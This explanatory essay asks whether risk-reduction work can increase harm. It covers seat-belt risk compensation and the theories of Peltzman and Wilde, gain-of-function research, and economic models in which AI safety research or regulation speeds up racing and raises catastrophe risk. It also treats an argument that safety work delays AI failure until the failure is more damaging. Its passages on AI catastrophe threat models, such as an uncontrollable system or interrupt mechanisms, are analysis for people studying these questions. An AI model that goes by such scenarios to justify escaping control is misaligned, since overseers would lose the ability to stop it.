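# Can a whole field of risk reduction do more harm than good? The arguments and the evidence

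## What it means to say that protection does net harm

Efforts to reduce a danger can also add to it. A driver who feels safer may drive faster, and a laboratory that studies a dangerous virus may let it escape. A sign-reversal argument is the stronger claim that a protective measure, or a whole field of protective work, on balance increases the harm it exists to reduce.

Critics have made that claim, or something close to it, in four long-running disputes.

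- Seat belts protect the people inside a car when it crashes. Some critics of belt laws say that belted drivers take more risks, which eats up the gain and kills pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists (the "non-occupants", whom a car's belts cannot protect).
- Vaccines raise a similar worry, since people who feel immune may drop other precautions, such as masks or condoms. The dispute is over whether they do, and whether the lapse could spread more disease than the vaccine prevents.
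- Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and a small part of it, gain-of-function research of concern, could make a pathogen more able to cause a pandemic. Supporters expect better vaccines and earlier warnings from that work, while opponents fear that one accident could kill more people than the research will ever save.
- AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Its critics, some of them inside the field, say that it also makes AI more capable and spurs companies to race, so that dangerous systems arrive sooner.

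### Offsets and reversals

The direct effect of a measure is the harm it would prevent if nobody changed their behaviour in response and it created no new danger. The offset share is the extra harm the measure causes divided by its direct effect. At an offset share of 0.3, the measure's net benefit is 70% of its direct effect. At 1 there is no net benefit, and above 1 the measure does net harm, which is a sign reversal. The break-even point is the size of the harmful side effect at which the net benefit is zero. Its unit depends on the case, and might be a percentage rise in crashes or a yearly probability of a laboratory accident.

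Traffic researchers have used the same idea with the opposite sign. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Evans (1991) wrote the actual change in safety as (1 + f) times the change engineers would expect if nobody altered their behaviour. The offset share is −f, and Evans calls the effect perverse when f is below −1. He sorted 24 comparisons by f and found examples across the whole range, including changes that improved safety more than expected.

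Two of his examples show the distance between an offset and a reversal. In an experiment by Evans and Herman, drivers waited in a stationary car to cross in front of an oncoming one. With a car that accelerated harder, they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter. The extra acceleration was worth 0.50 seconds, so they spent about three-quarters of the new safety margin and kept the rest. Painted pedestrian crossings went much further. Over five years a researcher named Herms counted 177 pedestrians hit in 400 marked crossings and 31 in 400 unmarked ones. More people used the marked crossings, but even relative to the number of users about twice as many were hit there. Evans's explanation is that the paint made pedestrians feel secure without making drivers more careful. (Nobody assigned pedestrians to crossings at random, so some of the gap may come from who chose to cross where.)

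Offsets are common, and finding one doesn't show a reversal. Even the economist Sam Peltzman, whose 1975 study of US car-safety rules made the idea famous, reported that the rules left driver deaths roughly unchanged. In *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2022) classes that finding as "futility, not perversity", which corresponds to an offset share of about 1. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman says it is ridiculous to think he opposes seat belts.

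### How much worse would people have to drive?

A simplified example shows how large a side effect may need to be before protection does net harm. Suppose nobody wears a seat belt in a country where 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 non-occupants die on the roads each year. Then everybody starts wearing one, and this cuts an occupant's risk of dying in a crash by 45%, the figure US road-safety officials use for people in the front seats of cars.

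| | Occupant deaths | Non-occupant deaths | Total | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No belts | 35,000 | 5,000 | 40,000 | – |
| Belts, driving unchanged | 19,250 | 5,000 | 24,250 | 0 |
| Belts, 20% more crashes | 23,100 | 6,000 | 29,100 | about 31% |
| Belts, about 65% more crashes | about 31,750 | about 8,250 | about 40,000 | 100% |

The direct effect is 15,750 lives. If drivers respond by having 20% more crashes, which would be a dramatic change in behaviour, 4,850 of those lives are lost again. The measure still saves 10,900 people a year. In general, if belts cut occupants' risk by a fraction e, and O occupants and N non-occupants died before, the break-even rise in crashes is

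eO / ((1 − e)O + N),

or 15,750 divided by 24,250, which gives the 65%.

In the imaginary country's 20% case, a critic could truthfully say that belts had caused more crashes and that an extra 1,000 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were dying every year. Both are real harms, and the second is a serious complaint about fairness, because the people killed get none of the protection. But neither shows that belts kill more people than they save.

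Among other simplifications, the example assumes that the extra crashes are no deadlier than the old ones and that the danger rises by the same proportion for everyone. If bolder driving mostly means faster driving, the extra crashes will be deadlier than average and the true break-even point will be below 65%.

The effect also depends on who is on the road. Suppose that in a second country, where many people walk or ride motorcycles, the same 40,000 deaths are split equally between occupants and non-occupants. Belts then reduce the total only to 31,000, and a 29% rise in crashes is enough to cancel the gain. Belts save lives in both countries if crashes rise by 5%, but a 40% rise means that they save lives only in the first country and increase deaths in the second.

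A conclusion is robust if it holds under reasonable changes to the assumptions, outcome measure, period and population. Stratil, Biallas and colleagues (2022) warn in *Anticipating & assessing adverse consequences of public health interventions* that a measure with a good record can still have adverse effects in a new setting. The length of a study can also affect its conclusion. Drivers may take years to get used to a safety device, so a one-year study could miss their response.

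### Harm of what kind, and compared with what?

Whether a policy does net harm can depend entirely on which outcome is measured. Sunstein describes an argument by Bubb and Pildes about workplace pensions that enrol employees automatically. More people join, but if the plan starts everyone at a contribution of 3% of pay, some people who would have chosen a higher rate stay at 3%, and total saving can fall. Whether the policy has backfired then depends on whether it was meant to increase membership or saving.

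Bavli (2023), in *When Public Health Goes Wrong*, reviews public-health research that makes a related distinction between "paradoxical effects", which are increases in the harm a programme targets, and "harmful externalities", which are harms of some other kind. Evaluators of an English programme to reduce teenage pregnancy found a paradoxical effect: pregnancy rates were higher among the girls who took part than in the comparison group. An opioid that relieves pain but causes addiction has a harmful externality. It may well do more harm than good, but it doesn't increase pain. Only paradoxical effects are sign reversals in the strict sense. The classification depends on how the goal is described, though. If the goal of prescribing is good health rather than pain relief, addiction counts directly against it.

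A claim of harm also depends on what the measure is compared with. Bavli's definition of a public health error covers any decision with substantially worse results than an available alternative, even if the decision did some good. Such an error is much easier to prove than net harm. In *The rhetoric of reaction, extended*, the behavioural scientists Chater and Loewenstein (2022) make this kind of charge against "nudges" (light-touch policies such as reminders and default options). They worry that nudges draw support away from taxes and regulation that would work better. Sunstein replies that the claim depends on what governments would have done if nobody had proposed nudges, and that no experiment can show this because history cannot be rerun. Any claim about what a field of research or a company has done to the world faces the same difficulty.

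### Four routes to harm

A critic who says that protection backfires may have any of four mechanisms in mind, and they call for quite different evidence.

People who use a protection may take more risk, which researchers call risk compensation. This is the mechanism in the seat belt and vaccine disputes. *Give PrEP a chance*, a 2019 article on drugs that prevent HIV infection, distinguishes it from disinhibition, in which a person stops caring about the risk, as a drunk person might. Someone who compensates still cares about the risk, but trades part of the new safety for something else, such as speed. Investigators can look for risk compensation directly by watching what protected people do.

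Protective work may create a hazard of its own. A laboratory that makes a virus more transmissible to study it risks an accident whether or not the research leads to a vaccine. In *Risk vs. Risk*, Graham and Wiener use the term "countervailing risks" for new dangers created by a policy meant to reduce another one. Bans can also create such risks. In *Redistributing Risk*, Whipple cites a warning that the main substitutes for the pesticide EDB might be no safer and had not been studied as closely.

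Protective work can also do harm less visibly, because its results may help advance the dangerous technology. A method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably makes it easier to control and also easier to sell. An increase in AI capabilities that results from safety work is called capability spillover. Its size depends on what would have happened without that work. If somebody else would have found the same method six months later, the safety researchers have brought the technology forward by six months at most.

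Finally, a company that sets out to build AI carefully may, by doing well, persuade its rivals to spend more and move faster. The harm lies in the difference between what the rivals did and what they would have done otherwise, which nobody can observe. This harm can occur without any user behaving recklessly or any laboratory having an accident.

### One measure, the next project and the whole field

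Critics also switch between claims of different scope. "Painted crossings get pedestrians killed" is about one measure. "Another million spent on road safety would do harm" is about the effect of additional spending. "Road-safety work has killed more people than it has saved" is about a whole field, and it doesn't follow from either of the others.

A field can do net good even if one of its projects does net harm. Suppose a field has ten projects. The first prevents 100 deaths, the second 90, and so on down to 10 for the tenth, and each project also causes 15 deaths. The field prevents 550 deaths and causes 150, so on balance it saves 400 lives. But the tenth project causes five more deaths than it prevents, and a funder who saw only that project would be right to stop it.

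A field might also have done great damage at the start, by publishing a dangerous method or setting off a race. Stopping now would undo none of that damage, and the field's next project might still be well worth doing. So a person could consistently believe that AI safety work has made the world more dangerous so far and also want more of it.

People have long judged movements only as a whole. The economist Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, describes how the radical opponents of the French Revolution refused to distinguish its good parts from its bad ones, or to admit that it had any good ones.

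### An old argument, sometimes right

The general study of such effects goes back at least to "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", a 1936 article by the sociologist Robert Merton. Merton listed several reasons why actions have unforeseen results. People may not know enough, or may reason badly, for example by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so much that they don't look past it, or may think it wrong to weigh consequences at all. A public prediction can also change the behaviour it was about. Merton added that unforeseen results are not necessarily bad.

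Hirschman used the name "perversity thesis" for the claim that an attempt to push society in one direction will move it in the opposite direction. His 1988 lecture grew into the 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*. He discussed the thesis alongside two other standard objections to reform: the futility thesis (the reform will change nothing) and the jeopardy thesis (it will endanger some earlier achievement). In the terms used above, futility means an offset share of 1 and perversity means a share above 1. Hirschman found the perversity thesis in attacks on the French Revolution, the extension of the vote and the welfare state. Critics of the English Poor Laws said that relief created paupers, and 150 years later Charles Murray said much the same of American welfare.

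The argument recurs strikingly often, but we can infer little from that about whether it is true in a given case. Edmund Burke predicted in 1790 that the French Revolution would end in oligarchy, and dictatorship did follow. Most local accounts of a 1936 land reform law in Colombia made the same kind of argument, holding that the law had only led landowners to evict their tenants. Hirschman reviewed the record and concluded that it had done a fair amount of good.

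Some people treat Hirschman's catalogue as a refutation, which is also a mistake. Sunstein suspects that many people who believe in perversity do so because they want to. He may be right, but a belief can be true even if the person holding it wants it to be. Chater and Loewenstein, whom Sunstein had accused of using this rhetoric, answered that pointing out a backfire "is not reactionary when it is true". Hirschman's book also drew criticism. His 1993 essay *The Rhetoric of Reaction — Two Years Later* cites a review by Jerry Muller titled "Albert Hirschman's Rhetoric of Recrimination".

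There is less evidence on how often protection backfires. In 1985, Whipple thought that nobody knew how common such shifts of risk were, but that many safety measures, perhaps most, worked without conspicuous ones. Hirschman expected true reversals to be rare. He thought side effects typically reduce the benefit without eliminating it, and gave compulsory seat belts as an example. He reasoned that policy-making is mostly repetitive, so officials see what went wrong last year and correct it. That fits road safety, where governments count deaths every year. It is a weaker reason for optimism about advanced AI or research on pandemic viruses, because the worst outcomes critics fear are rare or have never happened, and officials have had little chance to learn from them.

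## Models in which added safety leads to more risk

The argument that people will offset part of a safety gain by taking more risk began as economic theory. These models start with what a driver or company wants, derive what they would choose before and after a safety improvement, and compare the danger in the two cases. All the models below allow some offset, but they differ a good deal on when it should reach or exceed 100%.

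### A driver who trades safety for speed

Lave and Weber suggested in 1970 that added safety can lead to more risk, and Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, based a study of American car-safety rules on the idea. In his model, drivers benefit from driving faster or more aggressively, which he called "driving intensity". *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) traces that intensity to the wish to earn more and the loss a driver expects from a crash. Saving time on the road is worth money but makes a crash more likely.

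Let B(v) be the benefit of driving at intensity v, p(v) the probability of a crash, and L what a crash costs the driver. The driver picks the v that makes B(v) − p(v)L as large as possible, which means speeding up until

B′(v) = p′(v)L.

The left side is the benefit of driving slightly faster, and the right side is the crash harm that this adds. A seat belt lowers L, so at the old speed the benefit of driving slightly faster now exceeds the added harm, and the driver speeds up.

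That determines the direction of the response but not its size, which depends on how quickly extra speed loses its value and how steeply crash risk rises with speed. The table assumes that crash risk rises with the square of speed and that belts cut the harm from a crash by 45%. It compares three drivers who differ only in how much they value further increases in speed.

| If speed doubles, the value of a little more speed | Speed | Crashes | The driver's risk of death | Offset share (driver only) |
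|---|---|---|---|---|
| falls to an eighth | +16% | +35% | −26% | 43% |
| halves | +35% | +82% | no change | 100% |
| stays the same | +82% | +231% | +82% | 282% |

The bottom row is absurd, since nobody drives 82% faster because of a seat belt. But the equation allows all three rows, so ruling this one out takes some knowledge of how people actually drive.

Even the driver in the bottom row, who speeds up enough to more than cancel the belt's protection, is better off in their own judgment, because they chose the extra speed. Pedestrians are worse off in all three rows because crashes increase.

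From the theory alone, Peltzman concluded only that engineers' estimates of the lives saved "might be overstated". He estimated the size of the offset from statistics on road deaths.

### Wilde's risk thermostat

In 1982 the psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed the name "risk homeostasis" for a feedback loop in which people have a target level of risk and, when the danger drops below it, behave more dangerously until they are back at the target. *Wealth inhomogeneity applied to crash rate theory* compares this loop to a thermostat. *An Innovative Approach to Surveying the Geometry of Visibility Triangles*, a study of railway crossings, reports the theory in its broadest form. In that form, losses from accidents and lifestyle-related disease stay the same over time unless the target changes, so safer roads and cars would not reduce them for long.

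In Peltzman's model, a full return to the old risk is one of many possible outcomes (the middle row of the table), but Wilde argued that it is what normally happens.

Taken strictly, as a claim about each driver's own risk of death, the rule implies that making cars safer for their occupants would increase total deaths. In the first imaginary country described earlier, crashes would have to rise by 82% to bring occupant deaths back to 35,000. Deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists would then rise from 5,000 to about 9,100, and total deaths from 40,000 to about 44,100, an offset share of about 126%. The total would stay constant only if drivers counted strangers' deaths in their own target, which is a strong assumption for a theory about personal comfort with risk.

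The theory faces several other objections. People cannot compensate for protection they don't notice. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* contrasts better brakes, which encourage drivers to go faster, with shatterproof windscreens, which don't. Most drivers go for decades without a serious crash, so they have little way of telling whether their risk is above or below a target. And the traffic changes that Evans compared had widely varying effects, whereas the theory predicts that each would have had no net effect.

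If deaths fall after a safety measure, the theory's defenders can say that the target must have fallen too. Unless somebody measures the target separately, no result could count against the theory.

*Behind the Wheel of a Truck Simulator* describes the theory as debated but finds some empirical support for its core premise, that drivers compare the risk they see with a level they accept. It also describes a test based on that premise, in which people view 24 traffic situations and press a key at the point where they would no longer make a given manoeuvre. People do have such stopping points, but it doesn't follow that a whole country's accident losses stay fixed.

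### A single AI developer

An AI company deciding how powerful a system to release faces a choice similar to the driver's. The essay *notes on risk compensation* models the simplest case, a single developer with no rivals. Outsiders do an amount S of safety work. The developer then chooses a level of capability C, and the probability that the system causes no catastrophe is e^(−C/S). The developer gets a payoff of C + k if there is no catastrophe and nothing if there is one. The constant k is how much better life without the AI is than the catastrophe.

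The developer does best by choosing C = S − k, or by building nothing if S is below k. If it builds something, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−(1 − k/S)). When k is zero, that chance is about 37% however much safety work anyone does, so the benefit of safety work is fully offset. When k is positive, which the essay's author considers the more typical case, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls as safety work increases.

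Safety work can increase risk in this model because it makes capability less risky, which encourages the developer to pursue more of it. Doubling safety (S) lets the developer double capability (C) at the same risk. The essay compares safety work to better carrot-farming technology, which a government should fund if it wants people to eat more carrots, but not if it wants them to eat more potatoes. Carrots stand for capability and potatoes for survival. The essay also uses the example of air travel. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes than do now.

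Planes also show where the simple model goes wrong. It assumes that there is always more to gain from more capability, while there is only so much to gain from flying a plane faster or more recklessly. The picture changes if capability has a ceiling. Here k is 1 and the ceiling is 9:

| Safety work (S) | Capability (C) | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 5 | 4 | 45% |
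| 10 | 9 | 41% |
| 20 | 9 | 64% |
| 90 | 9 | 90% |

Safety work does harm until the developer reaches the ceiling, and after that it does only good. According to the essay, this U shape is probably typical, and aviation seems to have gone through it. The essay also predicts that compensation will be only partial in most real cases, partly because developers are often near a ceiling and partly because they take time to respond, during which everyone is safer.

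### Adding competitors

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe added rival developers to a model of this kind in a 2022 working paper. The group Modeling Cooperation built an interactive version with Trager. The group's announcement opens with a hypothetical puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems (to make them act on our values) and share it with every company, but the systems in use several years later are as risky as before.

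Each company faces a trade-off between safety and performance. It chooses a point on a curve that shows the best performance it can get at each level of safety. Suppose every company chooses a system with a 10% risk of disaster, and a discovery then halves the risk at every level of performance. If the companies kept performance the same, the risk would drop to 5%.

But a given gain in performance now reduces safety by less than it did, and a company that keeps its old system may lose to a rival that releases a stronger one. So the companies move along the new curve towards higher performance and more risk. They may continue until the risk is back at 10%, which would leave them with better AI but no gain in safety.

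This cannot happen if companies are already at what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where even a little more performance is prohibitively expensive. Suppose that companies care so little about safety that they are running the most capable systems they can build, at a 30% risk of disaster. The same discovery cuts the risk to 15%, and the companies cannot trade the added safety for more performance.

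The odd result is that safety research helps most reliably when companies are reckless. If they are already fairly careful, a small discovery may achieve nothing, and only a large one is sure to help. In one run of the web app, total safety stays flat as safe systems become cheaper to make, and it starts to rise only when the companies hit the boundary. (The model leaves out the possibility that a safety discovery encourages research that pushes the boundary outwards. Modeling Cooperation thinks that would bring back some of the compensation, though probably less than when companies are far from the boundary.)

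The worst case so far is an offset share of 1. Total risk can rise above its old level in this model, but only if the discovery works at all levels of performance and the companies' chances of winning depend on their performance according to a particular formula. Modeling Cooperation calls both assumptions "quite restrictive" and thinks the result is "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

The single-developer essay is less reassuring. It argues that if life without the AI is better than a catastrophe, and safety fears are holding capability far below its ceiling, we should typically expect added capability to more than offset the added safety. Much of the disagreement is about whether a safety discovery works equally well at every level of capability. The essay's formula assumes that it does, since doubling S allows twice the capability at the same risk, however capable the system already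 is. Modeling Cooperation treats this as a special case. A technique that makes today's systems safer but fails on much stronger ones gives a developer a reason to stay with today's systems. The essay therefore recommends work that protects the medium-capability systems companies were going to release anyway.

Faster safety research may not end a race either. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety advances at its own rate. Once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the safe level, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The model has an equilibrium in which both firms race, meaning that neither gains by changing course alone. If the risk of disaster rises in proportion to how far capability exceeds the safe level (a linear hazard), this equilibrium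 survives even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop. The result is about whether firms race, not whether total risk goes up, so it isn't a reversal.

### When more resources make a race more dangerous

Governments could also try to make AI safer by taxing computing power ("compute") to slow every company down, or by subsidising it for a careful company. In the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), either policy can backfire.

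Each company buys compute and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which improves the odds of avoiding a disaster. If X_p and X_s are the amounts it spends on each, then

performance p = B X_p^β, and safety s = A X_s^α p^(−θ).

A and B measure how productive the company is at each task, while α and β describe how fast safety and performance grow with compute. The most important parameter, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. It can be low or even negative if only safe products sell. For example, few people would buy a self-driving car that often crashed, however good it was otherwise.

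If a company multiplies its spending on both safety and performance by c, its odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by c^(α − θβ), so spending more lowers those odds when θ > α/β. If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, doubling all the compute lowers the odds by about 29%, because the added performance raises the risk more than the added safety reduces it. If θ is 0.5 instead, the same doubling raises the odds by about 19%. Companies also change how they divide their spending when the price of compute changes, but Jensen and colleagues found the same threshold after allowing for that. Among identical companies, more expensive compute makes disaster less likely if and only if θ > α/β. Below that threshold, a compute tax meant to improve safety makes disaster more likely.

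The effects of subsidising one company are even less predictable. A modest subsidy can make disaster more likely. A large enough subsidy can make it as unlikely as you like, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured company can afford to spend on safety. This result assumes a fixed prize for winning, and isn't strictly true if better performance is worth having for its own sake.

Helping the more careful company isn't always best either. Suppose one company thinks a disaster would be much worse than its rival does. If the careful company gets cheap compute, its rival may reduce safety to keep up, and the careful company's extra safety spending may not make up for it. Helping the less careful company relieves the pressure on it, and the careful one won't sacrifice as much safety in response. This is the safer policy for many parameter values.

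The equations were too complicated for general proofs, so Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many combinations of values. They describe their results as "robust observations about the model's behavior".

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also ask what happens when companies have more to spend, but their answer depends on how many companies there are. In their model, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, and each divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spreading a fixed pool of resources over more companies shifts spending towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

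Companies expect to gain from achieving AGI until their number exceeds a critical level. Beyond that, the risk is so great that AGI has negative expected value for them, but they race anyway. In a summary by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

In this model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when the number of companies is below the same critical number, because developers can then spend on safety as well as capability, but above that number it makes catastrophe more likely. Dziuda suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

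The 2023 and 2026 models could easily give a government opposite answers about whether to restrict compute. It would need to know θ, α and β to apply the 2023 model, and how the number of competitors compares with the critical size to apply the 2026 model.

### A safety standard that is too low

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) prove that in their model a legal minimum for safety can reduce safety, even when companies already exceed it.

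Most AI products pass through at least two companies. One develops a general-purpose model, and another adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. In the simplest version of the economic model, safety is a single number and customers pay more for a safer product. The general-purpose developer invests in safety first, the application developer can then add more, and the two share the revenue. Each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds, so adding twice as much costs four times as much.

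With an even split and one unit of revenue per unit of safety, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, giving the product a total of 0.50. Suppose a regulator requires only the application developer to deliver a product with at least 0.49. The general-purpose developer no longer needs to invest, because its partner must reach 0.49 or leave the market.

| | No rule | Minimum of 0.49 for the application developer only | Minimums of 0.50 and 1.00 for the two companies |
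|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by the general-purpose developer | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Safety added by the application developer | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| General-purpose developer's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Application developer's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

The rule has shifted nearly all the work and nearly all the loss to the application developer, which stays in business because a tiny profit is better than none. Without the rule, the general-purpose developer could not shift the work this way. If it invested nothing, the application developer would still add only 0.25, and both would lose revenue.

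A fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but a lower minimum can reduce safety more. With these numbers, a minimum of 0.38 lowers safety to 0.38. If the minimum is below 0.375, the general-purpose developer does better by investing as before, so the rule has no effect. A minimum of 0.50 or above cannot backfire, because it requires at least as much safety as the companies would have provided without the rule.

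Laufer and colleagues prove that a harmful minimum of this kind exists however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets some of it. The proof covers quadratic costs like those above, and they expect the result to hold for steeper cost curves. They also found the effect in simulations of a version of the model in which companies invest in performance as well as safety.

The last column of the table is more hopeful. When both companies face suitable minimums, safety doubles and each earns more than it did with no rule. They couldn't have reached this outcome by agreement without the law, because the application developer would gain by cutting its share of the investment at the last moment. In the Harris School of Public Policy summary, Bueno de Mesquita similarly says that companies in the AGI race that call for regulation may want it because common rules reduce the pressure to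 sacrifice safety.

### Whether the conditions hold

A model can prove that added safety could lead to more risk and identify the facts this depends on, but it cannot establish those facts. One commenter on the essay about a single developer disputed such a fact. The commenter argued that compensation requires "meaningful restraint", meaning that developers are holding back a lot for fear of an accident, and saw little sign of it. If companies are already going as fast as they can, safety work can't make them go faster. The essay's author agreed that there was not much restraint at the time, but expected more once AI became both far more valuable and far more dangerous. In that case, compensation would grow just as safety began to matter most.

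The commenter also argued that much of what people call safety research helps developers learn how dangerous a system is rather than making it safer. If this research brings companies closer to a shared view of the risk, the least worried company is less likely to press ahead alone. The models above leave out this benefit because "safety" in them only lowers the risk of a given system.

Some conditions are easier to check than others. A regulator can find out whether products already exceed a proposed minimum before writing it into law. Estimating θ is much harder. Jensen and colleagues assumed that safety grows with compute in the same mathematical form as performance, but noted that there was far less research on how safety scales. The critical number of companies in an AGI race is also hard to estimate, because it depends on how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be, which is much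 of what people disagree about.

Like the essay's author, Jensen and colleagues also assume that a disaster does the same amount of damage whenever it happens and however capable the system is. The argument that safer AI fails later and does more damage starts from the premise that this assumption is false.

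## The argument that safer AI fails later and does more damage

If an AI system is bound to fail one day, it may be better for it to fail while it is still weak. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) develop this idea into an argument that safety work is dangerous. On this argument, safety work does harm even if nobody becomes more reckless, because it postpones the failure until the system is powerful enough to do more damage. They present this as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to an implausible conclusion, and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to decide which premise to give up.

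### The doomed climber

Imagine watching a rock climber who you are certain will fall. Four feet up, she asks you for chalk. It will help her climb higher, but it won't prevent the fall. A fall from four feet will break a few bones, and a fall from much higher will kill her. It would be wrong to give her the chalk.

The AI version has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. ("Failure" means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
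2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. Only the first premise requires certainty. The others are about expectations, so high falls only have to be worse than low ones on average. Some high falls can still turn out better than some low ones, because there may be spikes and pillows on the ground. *Philosophical Studies* published the paper in 2025, and its abstract lists the same assumptions, including the "inevitability" of AI failure.

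Cappelen and colleagues note in a footnote that this argument has a limit. Once a climber is high enough for a fall to be fatal, climbing higher does not make the fall worse. Likewise, if extinction is the worst that AI can do, safety work on a system that could already cause it cannot make the failure more damaging. They are not sure there is a worst case, since an AI could also enslave people and torture them for eternity.

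### Why aircraft checklists are different

Cappelen and colleagues say that the same reasoning doesn't apply to some safety measures, such as sterilising surgical instruments, locking the front door or using checklists in aircraft maintenance. A checklist makes a crash less likely, and it doesn't obviously make a crash worse if one happens. Chalk, however, helps a climber get higher, where a fall is more dangerous.

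They concede that checklists may have contributed to larger planes, whose crashes kill more people, but argue that the benefits of mass air travel clearly outweigh the occasional crash. They say they would worry more if transport were heading towards vehicles that carried millions of people. They leave open whether the argument applies to nuclear safety, where one accident might trigger others.

Another reason to keep the checklists is that they can reduce total deaths even if they make the next crash worse. Suppose an airline without checklists has ten crashes that kill 20 people each. With checklists, it grows, buys bigger planes and has one crash that kills 150. That crash is much worse than any of the ten, but 50 fewer people die overall. Cappelen and colleagues say that having fewer disasters means a longer wait for the next one, which makes it worse. That may be true, but total harm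 goes up only if a single failure is so bad that the number of failures hardly matters, which is what they fear from AI.

The argument also depends on which safety measures resemble chalk. One commenter on a LessWrong post about the paper objected that safety advocates mainly want a pause in development, which keeps the climber near the ground. Cappelen and colleagues themselves list a ban on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that their argument might support, so it is an argument against measures that let development continue. Another commenter accepted that the argument applied to their own alignment proposals, but pointed out that developers seemed to be rushing ahead even when they knew of no promising methods.

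### Optimism, mitigation and holism

Cappelen and colleagues sort the possible replies into three groups. In one, optimists deny that a failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. If the potential damage has no limit, safety would have to come arbitrarily close to perfect. Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to this.

They call the first "bottlenecking". Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or a device that cuts the power, and none of these can realistically be made perfectly reliable. But this limits each safeguard more than it limits the whole system. If three independent safeguards each fail once in a hundred attempts, all three fail together once in a million. Much of that gain disappears if they share a weakness, such as being run by the same careless company.

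The "perfection barrier" is that safety requires precision, while a powerful system that acts at random will do plenty of harm. Hitting a bullseye that fills a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting the middle tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that even if more powerful AI is also better at safety work, a risk remains, which they call "equilibrium fluctuation". If AI's ability to protect and its ability to harm grow together, the balance between them will still fluctuate, and a brief lapse does more damage the later it comes. They compare this to Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger, where Superman may usually be ahead but a single bad day is enough for a disaster.

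People who favour mitigation accept that AI will fail and try to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary versions of this. If an AI is going to infect someone with a virus tomorrow, they think we should develop an antiviral, at least if that doesn't encourage faster AI development. But they expect the same three obstacles to limit mitigation, and think undoing damage is even harder than preventing it, much as it takes extraordinary control to cancel a ripple that anyone can make by throwing a stone into a pond.

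They also argue that mitigation can backfire by making the time of failure less predictable, even if the average time stays the same. Suppose the damage from a failure equals the square of the year in which it happens. A failure that is sure to come in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15, the average damage is 125. This result depends on damage continuing to grow. If damage can't exceed 100, perhaps because everyone is dead at that point, the average falls to 62.5, so unpredictability reduces the expected damage.

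The biggest concession in the argument is about handles fixed to the rock. Handles help the climber get higher, so she falls from further up, but she can also grab them as she falls and may do better with them overall. Many AI safeguards could work like this. A reliable way to interrupt a system might encourage a company to build a stronger one, but it would also limit the damage when that system misbehaved.

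Holists object to judging a policy by the first failure alone. In the paper's example, a terrorist is going to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first successful attack is 15 times as deadly, but saving it is still plainly right. If terrible AI disasters are coming whatever we do, we should likewise prevent the smaller ones that would come first.

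Cappelen and colleagues answer that we can't be sure the larger disasters are coming. A superintelligent AI might ignore us, as we ignore ants, and the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself. They can be sure of a failure that kills 10,000 people and unsure of one that kills everyone without contradicting themselves. But this doubt also helps defenders of safety work, because the catastrophe that safety work supposedly postpones may never happen.

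Other holists say that AI's benefits will outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues find this too speculative, since an AI that could cure cancer could also create a horrific virus. They accept the same kind of argument for aircraft, where the benefits are already visible and no crash can kill everyone.

### How likely does the late failure have to be?

The argument relies heavily on the premise that a failure is certain, which depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of a failure stays at 1% a year, there is a 63% chance of at least one within a century and a 99% chance within five centuries. If it starts at 1% and shrinks by a twentieth each year, the chance that a failure ever happens is only about 18%. Bottlenecking therefore weakens the case for optimism most if it stops the yearly risk from falling below some fixed level.

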